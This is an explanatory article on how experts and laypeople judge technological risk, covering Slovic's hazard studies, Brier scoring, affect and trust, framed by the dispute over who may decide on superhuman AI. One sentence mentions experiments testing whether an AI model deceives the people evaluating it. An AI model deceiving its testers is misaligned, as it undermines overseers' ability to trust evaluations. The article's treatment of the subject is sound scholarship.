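# Expert and lay judgments of risk, and who should decide on superhuman AI

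## What does it mean to judge a risk well?

Judging a technology's risk means estimating what harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared how specialists and the public make these estimates for hazards as different as smoking, surgery and nuclear power. The comparison now matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies are trying to build AI that exceeds human ability. Specialists disagree about how dangerous that is, and polls show that most of the public worries about it. Each group claims to have better judgment or a stronger right to decide.

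Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks; The Washington Times (2025) gave a similar definition and called such systems theoretical. By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but no model yet meets the definition of superhuman AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in India in 2026 that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within about two years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*.

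### Three questions in one dispute

In an interview in October 2026, Altman argued that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, reported that Altman nonetheless rejects catastrophic risks and loss of control. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that most people would refuse the trade if asked, and that nobody had elected Altman to make it. Austin added that the AI companies themselves warn of a non-zero chance of human extinction.

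That short exchange contains three separate questions:

- **The size of the risk.** Which harms could follow, how likely is each, and how bad would it be?
- **Acceptable risk.** How much of that risk is worth bearing for the benefits?
- **The right to decide.** Who may make a choice that binds everyone else?

People can agree on one of these and disagree on another. Two engineers may both put the chance of a disaster at 1%, but one may want to go ahead because a cure for a disease seems worth it. Two citizens may both find the risk tolerable, but one may deny that a company's board has the right to accept it for the rest of the world. Altman's remark also shows how easy it is to mistake one disagreement for another. A critic who thinks the same systems could well cause a catastrophe may share Altman's standard and dispute only the estimate.

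Expertise lets people directly answer only the question of how large a risk is. In *Risk Perceptions*, a 1997 review of how experts and laypeople assess hazards, Bostrom points out that experts know how often things have gone wrong, how they went wrong, and where to look for more information, which often makes their predictions much more reliable than uninformed ones.

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgment, not a measurement. Fischhoff, in *Acceptable Risk*, called the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies, because a technology that fell below it could continue without further worry. But measuring a technology's risk does not settle how low that risk should be. Experts can say what a further reduction would cost and what the alternatives are, but someone still has to weigh them. Who has the right to do so is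 a question of legitimacy, or what entitles a decision-maker to bind others, and knowing how a reactor works does not obviously confer it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, conceded as much about AI. According to Fortune (2025), he answered "No one. Honestly, no one" when Anderson Cooper asked him in a television interview who had elected him and Sam Altman.

The separation is imperfect because values also enter the estimate of a risk's size. Bostrom lists several definitions of risk that experts use. One is the worst possible outcome. Another is the average expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose one technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people and another is certain to kill 2,000. The second is riskier by expected loss, at 2,000 deaths against 1,000, but the first is far riskier by worst case. Two experts with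 the same data can therefore rank the technologies in opposite orders, and more data would not resolve their disagreement.

The choice of what to count also matters. A report of the US National Academies notes that a pollution study could cover either dioxins alone or the thousands of compounds in the class they belong to, and that this choice affects the result. It also describes comparisons of coal and nuclear power in the 1970s that left out the option of slowing the growth in energy demand. Counting deaths but not lost livelihoods in an assessment of AI is the same sort of choice. An expert estimate should therefore come with a statement of which harms it covers and how it combines them, though the need for such choices does not make the size of a risk a matter of taste.

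### Who counts as an expert

Here, an expert on a risk is someone with recognised training or work in the relevant field. Anyone else is a layperson, so a heart surgeon is a layperson on the risks of nuclear reactors. Studies define these terms differently, so interpreting a study's result requires knowing its definitions.

The line between experts and laypeople is particularly hard to draw with AI. A machine-learning engineer knows how to train a model and may know a good deal about how models fail. But whether a failure would spread into a catastrophe also depends on power grids, armies, laboratories and governments, which the engineer may never have studied. Judging the effects on schools or jobs takes different knowledge again. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, mentions the teacher deciding whether an AI tool belongs in the classroom, who has good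 reason to weigh in alongside the people who built it. The teacher is probably closer than they are to being an expert on what happens to the pupils.

The older research has the same weakness. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, re-examined the best-known comparison of expert and lay judgments, in which 15 experts rated 30 hazards, including mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. They thought it highly unlikely that the 15 had expert knowledge of every hazard, and asked whether these raters were truly experts.

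Superforecasters, by contrast, are generalists whom researchers select for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where people put probabilities on events and organisers later check what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes them as having a record of accuracy "over short time horizons". They have shown skill at predicting, usually on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and may have no training in the subject of a given question.

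### Keeping score

Where events happen often enough, nobody needs to argue about credentials, because the forecasts can speak for or against the forecaster. Two properties matter.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. In an example from Wright and colleagues, if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a large number of days, it rains on 70% of them. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

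The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines the two. For *N* yes-or-no events,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast probability of an event, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and Σ means adding up over all the events. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

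Take ten events, of which three occur, and three ways of forecasting them.

| Forecast | Penalty on the 3 that occur | Penalty on the 7 that do not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every time | 3 × 0.70² = 1.47 | 7 × 0.30² = 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 5% every time | 3 × 0.95² = 2.7075 | 7 × 0.05² = 0.0175 | 0.2725 |
| 90% for the 3, 10% for the 7 | 3 × 0.10² = 0.03 | 7 × 0.10² = 0.07 | 0.01 |

If three of ten events occur, a forecaster who says 30% for every event is calibrated but can't tell which three will occur. A forecaster who says 5% for every event is close to right on seven of them, but scores worse than one who says 50% for everything, because scoring penalizes the three large misses so heavily. A forecaster who says 90% for the three events that occur and 10% for the other seven has picked out the right events.

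It is possible to split the score so that both properties are visible:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

Base uncertainty depends only on how common the events are, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Always saying 30% gives 0 − 0 + 0.21. Always saying 5% adds a calibration error of (0.05 − 0.30)² = 0.0625. The 90% and 10% forecasts give 0.01 − 0.21 + 0.21. Their calibration error is 0.01 because they were slightly too close to 50%, since everything at 90% happened and nothing at 10% did.

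Scoring people's judgments also helps them improve. Wright and colleagues argue that experts judge probabilities well when the task lets them learn, which requires relevant data and regular feedback on earlier judgments. They call this learnability. Weather forecasters have both, and their calibration is excellent. Long experience alone is not enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study they were no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands come up, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention. Life insurance underwriters have a reason to pay attention but get little feedback, since a bad judgment may come to light only when a client dies 20 years into a policy. Their employers train them by checking whether their judgments resemble those of senior colleagues. This produces agreement, which is easy to mistake for accuracy when the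 people who agree hold senior posts. Wright and colleagues add that for major accidents in the nuclear industry, there may be no feedback at all.

### Events that have never happened

Human extinction is an extreme case of a risk whose forecasts are hard to score. Suppose one person puts the chance of it by 2100 at 10% and another at 1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores on that question are 0.01 and 0.0001, and the 1% forecast does better because lower scores are better. But it would do better nine times out of ten even if the true chance were 10%. Survival is only 1.1 times as probable under the 1% forecast as under the 10% forecast (0.99 divided by 0.90), so it would be very weak evidence for the lower figure. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Calibration can't be measured either, because that requires many similar events and there is only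 one human history.

In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be put to science but that science cannot answer, such as the probability of extremely improbable events. A correspondent replied in the same journal, in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The danger from superhuman AI seems to raise both kinds of question, since experiments may show whether a particular model deceives the people testing it, but no experiment will yield a frequency for extinction.

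What remains is indirect evidence, and each kind has a hole in it.

One check is coherence, which requires a person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability. For example, extinction from AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes together. Someone who breaks such rules cannot be reliably calibrated, but coherent judgments can still be wrong. Wright and colleagues compare them to a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, which gives the same wrong answer every time. Breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities makes an estimate coherent without making it accurate. Five steps at 50% each give about 3%, while five at 80% give about 33%, so moderate disagreement about the steps produces a tenfold difference in the result.

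A second approach is to look for early signs. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes clusters of short-run questions that bear on a long-run outcome. For a scenario in which AI upends white-collar work by 2040, experts in 2015 nominated three warning signs, trying to choose ones that would track the outcome closely without duplicating one another. Anyone can score forecasts of the signs within a few years, but at the start it is only an informed hunch that the signs predict the outcome.

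Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. These predictions can be scored within days, even when the question concerns the distant future. Karger and colleagues hope that the best way to predict careful people's forecasts is to work out the truth as carefully as they would. They call the method a silver standard and want to build trust in it by showing that it agrees with real outcomes where those exist. But if forecasters on both teams share a blind spot, they will score well and all be wrong.

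The remaining possibility is to trust long-run forecasts from people who have done well on short-run ones. A 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters made it possible to test this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, compared each participant's accuracy on those 38 with the same person's estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Good short-run forecasters were about as worried as poor ones, so their record gives no reason yet to prefer the higher or the lower estimates. Thirty-eight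 questions is not many, and several concerned slow-moving trends that a simple extrapolation predicted well. The next batch resolves in 2030, later than Altman expects the first forms of superintelligence.

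## How large is the gap between expert and lay judgments across technologies?

People's judgments of harm are easiest to check for deaths, because governments count them. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans to judge how common 41 causes of death were, from botulism to heart disease, and compared their answers with official statistics for 1968 to 1973. They had no expert group, so their results show how far lay judgments differ from the records but not from expert judgments.

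In one experiment, 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and how many times more. The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups usually got the order right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their mistakes were large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose strokes, and on average they answered that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Asthma killed 920 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average answer was 1.5 times as many.

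In another experiment, researchers told one group of students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the annual deaths from each of the other 40 causes. The estimates below are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very large answers.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 |
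| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4.2 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.41 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.05 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 0.14 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.04 |

The students guessed too high for causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and too low for causes that killed more. They also gave some causes far higher numbers than others of similar frequency. They put homicide at less than half its true figure, but that was still about twice what the overall pattern of their guesses predicted for a cause that common. Their figure for diabetes was about a third of what the pattern predicted. So they overestimated homicide only relative to less publicized causes of death. The local newspaper may have contributed to this. In the issues that the researchers sampled,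 it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide killed more people, and it reported no deaths from diabetes.

The students' estimates still rose with the true numbers, with a correlation of 0.89 on a logarithmic scale. The students knew roughly how the numbers ranked but were poor at judging how much they differed.

### Thirty hazards and four groups

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) is the best-known comparison of expert and lay judgments. Its participants were the panel of 15 experts whose breadth of knowledge Wright, Bolger and Rowe later questioned, and three lay groups: League of Women Voters members, college students, and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people who do community service. They all ranked 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying from each across US society as a whole.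 They then rated the least risky item 10 and the others in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the least risky item.

League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts judged it much less risky, relative to the other hazards, than the lay groups did. They also ranked police work and mountain climbing lower than the lay groups did, and electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays higher. The lay groups agreed that motorcycles, cars and handguns were highly risky and that vaccinations and home appliances were fairly safe.

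The lay groups also differed from one another. Active Club members thought pesticides and spray cans were much safer than the other two groups did, and students were more worried about contraceptives and food preservatives. The students and the Active Club ranked nuclear power seven places apart, a difference that a single "public" ranking would not show.

To see what people meant by risk, Slovic and colleagues compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 hazards. The correlation with these estimates was 0.92 for the experts' ratings, 0.62 for the League members', 0.56 for the Active Club's and 0.50 for the students'. Squaring these correlations shows that annual deaths can account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings and between 25% and 38% in the lay groups'. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts treated a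 technology's risk as the same thing as its annual deaths.

That 0.92 is a little less impressive than it looks. Statisticians can count deaths from handguns and airline crashes, but the figures for nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants came from uncertain calculations about processes that specialists only partly understood. For those hazards, the panel was agreeing with other experts' estimates, and there was no count to check either group against.

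League members and students expected nuclear power to cause few deaths in an ordinary year, but still ranked it first for risk. When asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official US assessment from 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against one in any given year. The comparison is inexact because prompt deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, which respondents may have included. Even so, experts and laypeople clearly disagreed about the size of a rare catastrophe, although their estimates of deaths in an ordinary year were not far apart.

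### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic and colleagues also asked all four groups to describe the hazards. This is the method of the psychometric paradigm, a research tradition in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. There were nine scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm is immediate or delayed
- how well the people exposed know the risk
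- how well science knows it
- whether a person's own skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Ratings on the nine scales are correlated. If the hazards people dread are mostly the ones they also consider catastrophic and deadly, a single score can stand in for all three ratings. Factor analysis finds such scores, called factors, from the correlations between every pair of scales across the 30 hazards. The first factor is the weighted combination of scales that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. The second is uncorrelated with the first and accounts for as much as possible of what remains. Researchers name each factor after the scales that contribute most to it.

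Two factors were enough to describe how people perceive hazards. The first, dread, covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. The second, usually called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

The pattern held in 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016, *What makes risk acceptable?*) repeated a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and others with 75 American adults recruited online, using the same 30 hazards and nine scales. Two factors again summarised the ratings. They accounted for 84% of the variation, compared with 80% in 1978, and a third would have added only 6%. The average ratings for three of the hazards show how the factors separate them.

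| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaded (7) or faced calmly (1) | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| Kills many at once (7) or one at a time (1) | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.01 |
| Certain to be fatal (7) or certain not to be (1) | 5.71 | 4.68 | 3.19 |
| Controllable (7) or uncontrollable (1) | 2.19 | 4.41 | 3.52 |
| Delayed (7) or immediate (1) | 4.39 | 2.23 | 5.74 |
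| Unknown (7) or known (1) to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 3.89 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, and people said they knew similarly little about each, but they dreaded nuclear power more. Motor vehicles are at the familiar end of the second factor, with dangers that are immediate and well known to drivers. The list did not include gene technology, but other researchers have since applied the same two factors to genetically modified food.

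In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unfamiliarity. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unfamiliarity, but it was still highly dreaded, and its average risk rating was second only to that of handguns. The order of risk across all 30 hazards had changed little, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. People had become more familiar with nuclear power, or at least felt that its risks were better understood, but it still did not seem safe to them.

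In the 2013 ratings, people rated hazards as riskier when they dreaded them more, but tended to give less familiar hazards lower risk ratings, since familiar ones such as handguns, smoking, fire fighting and police work came near the top. Dread and unfamiliarity together explained about 60% of the variation in average perceived risk.

These results are averages from small groups. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, only 33 people rated risk, while the other 42 rated benefits. Agreement among the 33 was 0.37, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averaging can make people's judgments look more consistent than they are. They surveyed no experts, so their study can show that lay views of nuclear power held steady, but not whether the gap between lay and expert views did.

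In the original comparison, experts and laypeople described the hazards similarly, and both saw nuclear power as involuntary, catastrophic and dreaded. But the experts' overall risk ratings had no relationship to any of the nine scales used to describe the hazards. The League members' and students' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from how much they dreaded each hazard, how deadly they thought a mishap would be and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. Experts and laypeople could therefore agree about what a reactor accident would be like and still disagree about whether those qualities should affect its risk rating.

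### The same questions for scientists and the public

Opinion surveys show how many experts and lay people think a particular technology is safe, which rankings of 30 hazards do not. In 2015 the Pew Research Center published paired surveys of 2,002 US adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society (Live Science, *From GMOs to Climate, Public Disagrees with Scientists*).

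| View | Scientists | Public | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% | +51 |
| Food grown with pesticides is generally safe to eat | 68% | 28% | +40 |
| Favour building more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | +20 |
| Childhood vaccines should be compulsory | 86% | 68% | +18 |
| Favour more use of genetically engineered plants for fuel | 78% | 68% | +10 |
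| Favour more fracking for oil and gas | 31% | 39% | −8 |
| Favour more offshore oil drilling | 32% | 52% | −20 |

Experts and the public disagree widely about genetically modified food, and the gap was the largest of the 13 that Pew measured. But most of the public supported using the same technique to make fuel, so people's concern about modified food does not seem to be about genetic engineering itself.

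Scientists were more cautious than the public about fracking and offshore drilling. They were also more likely to expect population growth to strain the world's resources badly (82% to 59%) and to attribute climate change to human activity (87% to 50%). These four results are exceptions to the generalization that the public fears technology and experts do not.

The questions also measure different things. Whether modified food is safe to eat depends mostly on the size of the risk, although people may have different standards for "generally safe". Whether to build more nuclear plants also depends on their cost, the alternatives and how much risk a person is willing to accept. The 20-point difference on nuclear power therefore doesn't measure how much the groups disagree about its dangers, and it can't be directly compared with the 51-point difference on modified food.

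AAAS members come from every discipline, so many of the scientists surveyed are themselves laypeople on modified food. Discipline made little difference on some questions. Earth scientists gave almost the same answer on climate change as the whole sample, 89% against 87%, and most scientists in every specialty favoured more nuclear plants. Specialties differed much more on fracking, which 53% of engineers wanted to expand, compared with 42% of earth scientists and only 25% of biological and medical scientists. The 28-point gap between engineers and biological and medical scientists is more than three times the 8-point gap between scientists as a whole and the public, so the "expert view" of fracking depends on which discipline is asked.

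### How much of the gap comes from expertise?

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with the public. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Even a large and consistent gap would not show that expertise caused it.

The first conclusion is surprising, because most of the nine studies had reported a difference. Besides the 15-member panel, the experts included toxicologists, nuclear scientists, computer scientists and aquatic scientists, and they generally saw less risk than the public did. Wright and colleagues describe only two exceptions. Managers responsible for preventing losses in North Sea oil and gas production saw its hazards much as laypeople did, and undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional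 analysts did.

Rowe and Wright base their case on how researchers obtained the differences. They found methodological weaknesses in the early studies, and in the later ones they found that the expert and lay groups also differed in social and demographic traits that correlate with judgments of risk. If men tend to see less risk than women, for example, a mostly male panel of toxicologists will see less risk than the public even if their expertise has no effect on their judgments.

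Pew's figures allow a rough test of this objection. Among the public, 37% thought modified food safe, including 47% of men, 28% of women and 49% of college graduates. Men were therefore 10 points above the public average, and graduates were 12 points above it. If the two effects simply added up, about 59% of male graduates would call modified food safe, compared with 88% of scientists. Sex and education might then account for about two fifths of the gap between scientists and the public, leaving 29 points unexplained. This estimate is crude, because men and graduates overlap, and people who become scientists may differ from other graduates in politics, income or trust in institutions even before their training. Still, a gap this large is hard to attribute entirely to who was in the sample. The objection has more force for nuclear power, where the gap is only 20 points.

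The 30-hazard study has a different problem. Wright and colleagues point out that its experts rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than any of the lay groups did, while experts in most later studies saw less risk than the public. The experts in the 30-hazard study had used a much wider range of numbers, and since everyone's scale began at 10, a wider range pushes most ratings up. Only the order and spacing of the hazards are therefore very informative when comparing the groups. The experts ranked nuclear power lower than the lay groups did, and that finding stands, but the study doesn't support the claim that experts in general see technologies as safer.

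The researchers asked participants to rate "risk" and then compared the answers with deaths, without making clear to the lay groups that deaths were the standard. A League member who rated nuclear power as high risk because it was uncontrollable and could cause a catastrophe was not wrong about annual deaths, because she had not been asked to estimate them. The lay correlations of 0.50 to 0.62 may therefore understate what laypeople knew.

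This weakens the case for experts' greater accuracy more than the case that experts and lay people differ. According to Wright and colleagues, only one of the nine studies, the one with 15 experts, had checked risk ratings against actual frequencies, so the common belief that experts judge risks more accurately had rested on that panel. The other studies didn't make this check, so they aren't evidence that experts are no better.

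In 2002, Wright and others gave life insurance underwriters and students a version of the causes-of-death task. Both groups put the causes in roughly the right order and overestimated how often nearly all of them occur. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at judging how many times deadlier one cause was than another, though they too underestimated the differences between common and rare causes.

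## Why do experts and laypeople disagree?

Differences in sex and education between expert and lay samples probably explain only part of the gap in their judgments. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the rest. Some imply that the public makes mistakes, others imply that experts do, and one allows both groups to be right.

### Different meanings of risk

In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. According to Bostrom, polls from about the same time showed that the public was most concerned about chemical waste disposal and water pollution, and much less about indoor air pollution such as radon.

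People may rate a risk differently depending on whether someone is responsible for it and whether those exposed agreed to it, even though neither changes how many people die. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, while a waste dump has an owner and neighbours who may never have agreed to it. Dread also affected how people rated risk in the ratings of 30 hazards.

Suppose an engineer and a local resident compare a dangerous sport with a chemical plant. They agree that the sport kills 100 people a year, one at a time, and that everyone who takes part has chosen to. They also agree that the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exploding and killing 50,000 neighbours. The engineer counts expected deaths. The resident counts a death as 1.5 times as bad if the victim did not consent to the risk, and 1.5 times as bad again if the death is part of a catastrophe.

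| | Sport | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 50 |
| After weighting for lack of consent | 100 | 75 |
| After also weighting for catastrophe | 100 | 112.5 |

The engineer and the resident agree on every fact, but the engineer ranks the sport as riskier and the resident ranks the plant as riskier. It takes both of the resident's weights to reverse the order. Someone else might add a weight for unfairness, if the plant's profits go to people who live far away, or for irreversibility, if an explosion would make the town uninhabitable.

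A disagreement about how to weight deaths isn't evidence that either side is wrong. The engineer who treats all deaths alike has also chosen weights, by giving each death a weight of 1. Experts are wrong only if they present their own weights as a measurement and the resident's as a mistake.

The defence works only when people have the facts roughly right, and we can't tell whether they do from how they rank risks. A homeowner might ignore radon because nobody is to blame for it, which is a value judgment, or because they don't know it causes lung cancer. Some lay judgments are also hard to defend whatever a person's values. Bostrom notes that people tend to underestimate how much risk builds up over repeated exposures. A 1% chance of harm on each of 100 independent occasions gives a 63% chance of harm at least once. People also tend to prefer eliminating a small risk to greatly reducing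 another, even though ending a hazard that kills 10 people a year saves fewer lives than cutting the deaths from another from 100 to 80.

### Feeling as a shortcut

People tend to rate vaccines and antibiotics as high in benefit and low in risk, and cigarettes and food additives as low in benefit and high in risk. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this pattern with two measures and linked it to a person's overall opinion of the technology. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, will tend to see it as both useful and safe. Among the technologies people use, however, actual risk and benefit should tend to rise together, because people have little reason to keep one that is dangerous and nearly useless.

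The proposed explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut based on affect, the feeling that something is good or bad. People use this feeling to judge both risks and benefits instead of working out each separately.

People asked about risk may instead deliberately subtract the benefits and report what is left. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to rule this out by giving people less time to think. Hurrying people should strengthen the pattern if it comes from a quick feeling, but not if it comes from careful subtraction.

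Researchers asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and surfing. About half could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and the correlation was more negative under pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with pressure and 0.07 without.

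The evidence was weaker in each student's ratings of the whole list. Excluding cigarettes and solar power, which had extreme ratings, the average correlation within a student's answers was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, and the difference was only borderline statistically significant. For nuclear power plants, even the hurried students' correlation of −0.30 was not statistically significant.

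In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about only a technology's risk or only its benefit, and checked whether their rating of the other changed. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10 before and after reading the information.

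| Information given | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The first three results fit the affect heuristic, but the fourth does not, because bad news about a technology's usefulness should have made it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues add that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the pattern. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

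Whatever the mechanism, this is an error in estimating the size of a risk, since the dangers of natural gas have no bearing on how well it heats a house. But these experiments did not compare experts with the public, so they can't show that it is mainly laypeople who make this error. The same shortcut would lead an engineer who admires a technology to underestimate its risks.

### Trust in the people who manage the risk

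Most laypeople cannot check a reactor's safety calculations, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who made them. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. In his view, technological and social changes that destroy trust make these conflicts worse.

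Slovic also argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. To test this, he and others showed people 45 statements about how a nuclear plant was run, such as that its record-keeping was good or poor, and asked how much each would change their trust in the managers. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed the answers and found that bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points on a seven-point scale, while good news raised it by only 3.07. Slovic thought trust was easier to destroy because bad news usually comes as a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often just a day on which nothing went wrong.

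Eiser and White suspected that the result also depended on the choice of industry. Many people already disliked nuclear power, so bad news about it confirmed what they thought. They gave people six good and six bad events, set in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had more effect than good news for nuclear power, but good news had more effect for pharmaceuticals.

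Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found something similar when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events in line with those views. Bad news still had more effect than good news on people in the middle, so the asymmetry seems to be real for the undecided.

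The type of good news also matters. In Eiser and White's comparison of the two industries, a single good incident at a nuclear plant raised trust by 0.83 points on a scale from −3 to +3, but a good general policy raised it by 1.69, about as much as a bad policy lowered it. Even a disaster may change fewer minds than the asymmetry suggests. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and contacted them again afterward. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

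It is less clear that distrust makes people see more risk, since people who already think a technology is dangerous may distrust its managers for that reason. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, points out that most of the research uses surveys, which provide little evidence of whether distrust or perceived risk comes first, and that trust matters more for some hazards and groups of people than for others.

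*Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) contradicted an influential account that people rely on trust when they feel they know little about a hazard. That account came from a study of 90 students published in 2000, which the 2024 study repeated with 1,070 people and 33 risks. Further analyses, which the researchers had not specified in advance, suggested that trust matters more when people feel they have too little control over a risk. If so, teaching people more about a technology would not necessarily make them rely less on trust in whoever runs it.

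Laypeople can reasonably rely on trust when they judge risks. If a plant's managers have falsified records, a resident has good reason to doubt their accident estimate. The falsified records may also be a reason to doubt experts' calculations that assume staff will follow the rules. Bostrom cites work by Wynne, who found that experts can give too little weight to the assumptions about behaviour in their analyses. But some people dismiss good news about an industry and accept bad news because they already dislike it, and their distrust is then poor evidence about how well it is run.

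### Worldview and the ability to reason

If the public disagreed with scientists mainly because it knew too little science, people who knew more should agree more with scientists and with one another. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this with 1,540 American adults in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012). Participants rated the risks of climate change and nuclear power from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions, and solved word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

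They also answered questions about their values. The researchers called people "hierarchical individualists" if they favoured clear social ranks and thought individuals should look after themselves. "Egalitarian communitarians" favoured more equality and more collective responsibility. On average, the first group rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 and the second at 7.4.

People with more scientific knowledge and numeracy were slightly less worried about climate change overall, but they were also more divided. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two groups on nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

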